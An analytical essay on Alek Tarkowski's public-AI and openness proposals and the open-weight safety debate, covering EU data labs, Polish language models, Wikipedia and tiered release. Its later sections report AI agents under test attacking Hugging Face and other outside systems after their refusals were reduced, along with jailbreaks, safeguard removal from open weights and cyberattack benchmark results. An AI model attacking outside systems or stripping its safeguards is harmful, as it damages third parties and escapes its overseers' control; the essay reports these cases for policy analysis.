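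The Commission plans to set up data labs inside its AI factories, the supercomputing centres it has upgraded for AI, to connect data holders with developers. A strategy text from the Council of the EU describes services such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names and other identifiers in a dataset. Tarkowski and Sieker worry that the labs will become "mere service hubs for private startups." They want each lab to act as steward of a European data commons, with clear rules for access, a role for the communities concerned and licences that favour the public interest.

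If a start-up wanted hospital records, a lab under the narrower plan would remove the names and pass the data on. Under Tarkowski's proposal, the lab would also work out with hospitals and patients which uses to allow and what the start-up should give in return. The *European Data Union Strategy consultation response* (2025) from Open Future, his organisation, had already described this commons as a network of labs, data spaces and other sources. It rejected the single central platform that Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, had suggested in a report on the EU's single market.

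### Polish language models

Tarkowski's most detailed evidence that small public projects can work comes from Poland. In Open Future's *AI Speaks Polish* (2024), he, Kuba Piwowar of Centrum Cyfrowe and Michał Owczarek of SWPS University studied two efforts to build models for Polish, which the large companies had served poorly.

SpeakLeash is a grassroots community that assembled a Polish dataset and then, in April 2024, released a model called Bielik. It built the later 11-billion-parameter version with Cyfronet, an academic computing centre in Kraków. A consortium of Polish research institutions built PLLuM, a set of models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), the consortium made them by further training Meta's Llama and Mistral's models on Polish text.

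Investment in the PLLuM language model had reached 14.5 million złoty (about €3.4 million) by the time it was ready for use, according to *PLLuM*, an account by OPI PIB, one of the institutes involved. More than fifty experts wrote example prompts and answers or graded the model's responses. *Launch of the New PLLuM Language Models*, from the Institute of Slavic Studies of the Polish Academy of Sciences, reports that the consortium has since released eleven more models, which can draft over twenty types of official document.

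There is less evidence on how good the models are. Bielik is state of the art for Polish by its developers' own assessment. In XYZ's *Why Polish AI doesn’t have to play catch-up*, one of them disputes a study that compared Polish models with Western ones, arguing that small models need careful configuration for each task. If so, an office without technical staff will get less out of them.

The most important test is whether anyone uses them. The Polish government planned to put a PLLuM assistant into mObywatel, its app for citizens. Interoperable Europe, an EU portal, presented this as a success for open source. After a reader pointed out that one licence restricts how people can use the model, the portal corrected its article to say that only some PLLuM models are fully open. Restrictions on use were also one of the faults Tarkowski found in Llama 2.

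The Polish cases show that a volunteer community and a public consortium can each produce a working model, in PLLuM's case for a few million euros, but not that such models reduce anyone's dependence on large companies. PLLuM's developers started with weights that Meta and Mistral chose to release. If those companies stopped releasing weights, the developers would have to find another base model or pay for much more computing. Sieker and colleagues also say that small developers, including Bielik's, typically lack the resources to maintain their models.

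### Wikipedia

Wikipedia, by contrast, is a commons that already works, but generative AI may weaken it. Tarkowski's report *Collective intelligence vs artificial intelligence*, published on 29 January 2026, examines how generative AI is changing Wikipedia and the tension between its volunteer community and commercial platforms. Open Future's *Publications* lists him as the only author.

Sieker and colleagues cite the Wikimedia Foundation's finding that rapidly growing traffic from AI companies' crawlers has become a financial burden. Wikipedia therefore gives AI companies some of their best training text and also pays to deliver it. This is better evidence for the paradox of open than the face-recognition datasets were, because it shows who gains and who bears a cost.

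Tarkowski is close to his subject because he sits on the board of Wikimedia Europe. Wikipedia is also so unusual in its size, age and number of volunteers that lessons from it may not apply to a new data commons, which would have to attract contributors before keeping them became a problem.

### Does openness leave power where it is?

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker made the best-known case against expecting much from open AI in *Open (For Business)* (2023). They accept that openness can make systems easier to inspect, reuse and extend, but argue that only a few companies can afford the computing power, data and labour needed to build and run large models. Those companies also gain from openness, because outsiders improve their tools for free and the "open" label helps them argue for lighter regulation. Anyone can use PyTorch, for example, but Meta keeps a leading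 role in the ecosystem around it.

Open Future mostly agrees. Tarkowski and Warso cite the paper to support their own argument, and the organisation invited its authors to one of its community calls. Open Future replies that openness is necessary but needs other measures alongside it. Besides data commons and public computers, it has proposed a levy on commercial AI systems to fund public infrastructure. It also wants the EU to regulate foundation models under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, and to make those platforms give others access to their training data.

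This answers part of the objection, because a ministry with an open model and time on a public computer doesn't have to accept a foreign company's prices. But Sieker and colleagues concede that even using public investment to reshape the AI market may be "too ambitious or unrealistic." They aim only to reduce dependence, so the dominant companies would keep most of their power.

The proposal's own terms create a more awkward problem. Public AI promises universal access under open-source terms, so Google or Meta could use a publicly funded model as freely as a school could. This is another instance of the paradox of open. The white paper asks those who benefit to pass on the same principles, but an ordinary open-source licence can't exclude the largest companies or restrict what they do. Tarkowski saw the appeal of a cap on large users when he examined Llama 2, but the public AI papers don't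 take up the idea.

### Costs, chips and gigafactories

The white paper explicitly leaves out the economics of deploying public AI, which is a serious gap in a plan for spending public money. Building a model costs money, and so does the computing power it uses for every answer. Sieker and colleagues say governments would have to pay for this computing power over the long term, but they don't estimate the cost.

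The available figures suggest that a capstone model would be expensive. Tarkowski and Sieker cite a report that training GPT-5, a 2025 model, took about 100,000 specialised chips and $500 million per run. One run would cost more than ten times OpenEuroLLM's entire budget. They answer that public models don't need to match the strongest commercial ones, and that cheaper methods have narrowed the gap, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed. But DeepSeek is well funded, and a model that has to stay near the frontier needs to be replaced repeatedly. Small models like Poland's are much easier to justify on cost.

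The chips are a harder constraint. In 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC made 90 per cent of the advanced logic chips used for AI, and software that runs only on Nvidia's hardware ties developers to that company. Even level 6 of the gradient, which Sieker and colleagues describe as free from commercial dependencies, relies on this supply chain. Tarkowski and Sieker accept that Europe can't escape it, and they use "sovereignty" to mean resilience, for instance keeping the computers for hospitals and defence inside the EU under European operators. That would protect a hospital if an American cloud company cut off its service, but not if a foreign government blocked the sale of replacement chips.

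Each gigafactory is supposed to hold more than 100,000 advanced AI chips, compared with up to 25,000 in the largest AI factories. The EU's fund would cover roughly a third of the capital cost, and private investors would have to provide most of the rest. In January 2026 the Council adopted the amended regulation that covers these sites and provides for public-private partnerships to run them, according to humanxai's *Today, 23.02.2026* (2026).

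Tarkowski and Sieker's best criticism of the plan is about demand. A gigafactory normally depends on one or two companies that constantly train huge models, and Europe has only one plausible candidate, Mistral. So they want the gigafactories to serve many smaller customers, including public bodies, and to offer storage for open datasets and ready-made access to open models. This would suit public AI, but many public-interest projects, by their own account, don't need extreme computing power. That weakens the case for building at this scale, and investors covering most of the cost may prefer customers who can pay more than a school or a library.

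## Openness and safety: his argument and the evidence on open weights

The public AI papers call for a European model that is permanently open and close to the best commercial systems. Anyone could download such a model, including criminals, and nobody could take it back. Tarkowski had argued that openness makes AI safer before that proposal, in a March 2023 reply to a call for a pause in AI development.

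### The reply to the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, asked for an immediate six-month moratorium on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Tarkowski answered a day later in Open Future's *AI is already out there. We need commons-based governance, not a moratorium* (2023).

He first criticizes the letter for focusing on speculative catastrophes, which he calls "criti-hype," criticism that feeds on an industry's hype and adds to it. His example is a line about labs racing to build "ever more powerful digital minds." He argues that the harms AI does to society are often much more mundane, and that better governance would help with systems already in use, while a ban on training future models would not. He mentions his own work on face-recognition datasets because the governance of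 training data gets less attention than talk of nonhuman minds, though experts consider it just as important.

He also rejects the choice he sees between open and closed research. He argues that social harms call for governing the technology democratically rather than containing it. In his view, people who worry about safety should therefore want models, datasets and the other parts of AI systems to be available for scrutiny.

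Tarkowski supported some of the letter's ideas for stronger governance, though he didn't specify which. He complained that it left out transparency, attribution and traceability.

His argument is weakest where it moves from present harms to future ones. The harm face recognition does now is not evidence of how dangerous later models will be, and a government can regulate both. The letter's proposed moratorium on training would also have stopped both closed and open labs, so supporting it did not really require choosing between open and closed. His point about scrutiny is stronger, because people have little reason to trust a company's assurance that its model is safe if nobody outside the company can check it.

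On this argument, regulation should treat openness as a means to safety, and open developers have no reason to expect a complete exemption. The joint paper that Open Future signed four months later also accepted baseline duties for open models. The record of Tarkowski's views on these risks dates from 2023 and doesn't include his opinion of the open models of 2026.

### Warso's free-expression argument

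In October 2023 his colleague Zuzanna Warso took up the narrower question of whether governments may stop developers from publishing a model. She was responding to Elizabeth Seger and others, who argued in a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI that some highly capable models, likely to arrive soon, would carry extreme risks that outweigh the benefits of open release. They thought developers should not open-source such models and governments should back this up with measures such as licensing, liability and fines.

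Warso replies in Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* (2023) that computer code is a form of expression. The First Amendment protects it in the United States, and Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects researchers who publish their results. She argues that this protection also covers the other components of a model. Governments may still restrict release, but any restriction must be proportionate to its aim and based on concrete evidence.

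She did not think the 2023 evidence was good enough. She wrote that most misuse did not depend on whether a model was open, since people had also made forbidden images with closed models such as OpenAI's DALL-E. She compared an open model to a book that explains how to set up a life-sciences laboratory. A malicious reader could use the book to explore dangerous substances, but that wouldn't justify banning it. She wanted lawmakers to regulate how people use models and to make societies more resilient.

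The argument is more convincing for code than for weights. Programmers write code partly for people to read, whereas a training run produces weights that nobody can read. The book is also a poor comparison for recent models, because a model running as an agent can do much of the work that a book leaves entirely to its reader.

Warso's proportionality test holds up against both objections because its result depends on the evidence. Under the same principle, a restriction that was excessive in 2023 might be justified later for a more dangerous model.

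Seger has since co-written a paper with researchers from Hugging Face, Stanford and the British government. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) sets out 16 unsolved problems in making open models safer. Casper and colleagues conclude that the field needs openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights. Tarkowski had asked safety advocates for something similar in 2023.

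### Inspection and misuse

Openness makes a model's flaws easier to find, as the Lensa case showed for training data. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that some safety research, including its own, requires access to weights.

Inspection does not stop someone from misusing a model they have already downloaded. The developer of a closed model can watch for abuse, improve its safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses these options, and users can remove the model's safeguards. If a researcher then discovers that the model is good at breaking into company networks, that helps defenders prepare, but attackers still have their copies.

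Tarkowski had already encountered this problem with data, when copies of MegaFace still existed after the dataset was withdrawn. The lesson he and Warso drew from that case suggests that developers should do most of their safety work on a model before they publish its weights.

His case for scrutiny also fits many of today's open models badly, because their developers, like DeepSeek with V4, release the weights but disclose little about the data. Outsiders therefore get the weights, which people can misuse, but little information about the data, which he most wanted them to inspect. A developer could instead describe its data in full and keep the weights on its own servers, which would allow much of the scrutiny he wants without an irreversible release.

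### Marginal risk

Closed models and ordinary tools can also do harm, so judging an open release requires estimating its *marginal risk*, the harm it adds beyond what those alternatives already allow. If a search engine gives a fraudster the same help, the marginal risk is small, even if the model's answer looks alarming. Warso's comparison with DALL-E is an argument of this kind.

The result of a risk assessment depends on the baseline. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company decided to release its Inkling models. The company ran its own evaluations, had four independent organisations test the models, and further trained them to find out how harmful they could become. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This comparison is reasonable for a single company, but if every developer measures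 itself against the last open release, small increases in risk could add up to a large one that nobody has assessed.

In 2025 it was still reasonable to argue that the marginal risk was low. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argued that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, and that governments should restrict open models only on confident evidence. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, agreed that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety, since models were improving quickly and a developer can't undo a release.

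### How far open models trail closed ones

The capability gap matters because it shows how long a dangerous ability stays under a company's control. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collects the group's estimates of the gap. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested individual models, mostly on cyberattacks.

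| Source | Ability | Open models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall | Leading models, on average | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | Leading models since January 2026, on average | 4 |
| AISI, internal tests | Cyber | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
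| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Epoch AI's overall gap grew slightly, and its cyber estimate can't be compared directly with AISI's because the tests differ, so these figures don't show a steady narrowing. But by every estimate, models that anyone can download roughly match what the best closed models could do months earlier.

AISI used 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. One simulation is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, stalled around step 11. AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reports that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The institutes judged Kimi K3 "capable of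 autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directs it and gives it initial access. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so the results are weaker evidence about attacks on well-protected companies.

The lower price of open-weight models adds to the concern. At advertised prices, a long run on AISI's networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

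### Refusals and recorded misuse

The safety non-profit SaferAI gave the open-weight model GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could serve good or bad ends. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Another non-profit, FAR.AI, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards, in two other closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though their developers can at least fix these flaws.

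Z.ai took more care with its next model, GLM-5.3. It delayed the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). After tests with vetted security partners, it released them under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Epoch AI later used the model to turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes reached users, succeeding for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

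All of this shows what models can do in the hands of researchers, but the evidence of what criminals have done with open models is weaker. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* reports thousands of models on Hugging Face with their safeguards removed, and cites security researchers who have documented the use of both purpose-built malicious models and jailbroken general ones in cybercrime. It doesn't estimate how much of that crime would have happened without open models, which is needed to measure marginal risk. Still, Warso's claim that misuse mostly doesn't depend on openness is much harder to defend for hacking in 2026 than it was for image generation in 2023.

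### Tiered release

The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank where Özcan and colleagues work, wants developers to earn the right to release models openly by showing that they are safe. Under its proposal, most models could stay fully open. Developers would offer the most capable ones only to vetted researchers, or let people experiment with them in a secure environment without giving them the weights. Government safety institutes would lead in setting the thresholds.

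Özcan and colleagues use UK Biobank as one of their models for restricted access, and Tarkowski and Warso also use it as an example of a well-run data commons. The first of the six principles for data, to share as much as possible with necessary restrictions, would describe tiered release quite well. The main difference is that Tarkowski wants the affected community to help set the terms, while the think tank relies on safety institutes and specialists to decide.

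They disagree more sharply about data. Özcan and colleagues argue that releasing training data and code along with the weights gives attackers more material to use. In a later response, the think tank adds that specialised datasets, for instance in biology, can be harder to obtain than the models themselves, so governments might do better to protect the datasets. Tarkowski's principles allow a steward to restrict a sensitive dataset, but in his 2023 reply he asks for datasets to be open to scrutiny without making that exception.

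Tiered release would also create a problem for public AI. If the European model came close enough to the frontier to cross a safety threshold, its makers might have to restrict it, and it would no longer be permanently open.

Enforcement is the weak point of any such scheme. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from CEPS, another Brussels think tank, points out that the AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models reach foreign developers but not copied files. Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, yet people could still download the weights. CEPS suggests placing obligations on platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub. That might slow the spread of a dangerous model, though copies would still circulate elsewhere.

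### The industry letter of July 2026

Kimi K3's debut alarmed Silicon Valley and prompted technology companies to defend open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Their letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI.

It concedes that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse." But it argues that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders can't detect, and that many independent testers will find more weaknesses than one company. It adds that defenders need models as capable as those the attackers use.

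Tarkowski made the argument about scrutiny three years earlier. Like him, the letter's signatories also call for public investment in computing and shared datasets, but they don't call for a duty to disclose training data or accept any baseline obligations for open developers. Many of them are the kind of company that, according to the paradox of open, gains most from openness. Yet GitHub, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which signed the 2023 position paper with Open Future, signed this letter too.

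Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that a lab can cut off only its own customers, and that the strongest open models come from companies mostly outside the US government's reach. This is a good objection to an American ban, but a weaker one to testing models before release, at least where the developer cooperates.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that his company had never advocated a ban. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubts that wide access favours defenders. He fears that in biology a model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with free ones, but the tests would apply to its own products too.

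Amodei's proposal looks a lot like the 2023 coalition's, which also proposed stricter duties for the most capable models. Even AI Frontiers, which opposes most limits on open models, would accept outside evaluations before release if necessary. The harder disagreement is over what should happen when a model fails its tests, because Warso's argument casts doubt on a right to withhold the weights.

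### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed an attack by autonomous AI agents, and five days later OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. In a statement quoted in *I'm the AGI that's wiping out humanity. Here's how* (Moon, 2026), OpenAI said it was testing several models, including one not yet released, on a benchmark of hacking skills. It had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such tasks for the test. Later disclosures linked OpenAI's agents to other incidents, including one involving Australia's Medicare system.

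These incidents fall far short of the catastrophes that Tarkowski called speculative in 2023. But agents have now attacked an outside organisation during a test, so that risk is no longer speculative, and the pause letter's complaint about an "out-of-control race" has more substance than he allowed. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, whom Moon also quotes, calls the incidents "totally preventable" and blames badly designed sandboxes, the enclosures meant to isolate software under test. If LeCun is right, the incidents were a failure of ordinary governance, the issue Tarkowski wanted people to focus on.

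The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the incident involved no open weights, and argues that it counts against relying on closed systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself. But OpenAI's models had reduced refusals, and anyone who downloads an open model can reduce its refusals to a similar level. OpenAI could also shut down its agents, whereas no developer can shut down copies of a model on other people's computers.

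Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* separates crime from the danger that AI escapes human control. It considers open weights a limited threat to human control because closed models are about six months ahead. If the closed labs have their own models under control, that lead will give them time to warn everyone and prepare. The July attack casts doubt on whether the labs have that control.

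In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement did not demand an immediate halt. Tarkowski's charge of hype is harder to apply to a request for tools than to a warning about digital minds, though some signatories still profit from the impression that their products are powerful.

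His demand for scrutiny also needs adapting to such cases. One of the models in the July attack was still unreleased, so inspection at release would have come too late. Outsiders would have needed access to OpenAI's internal tests and the security around them.
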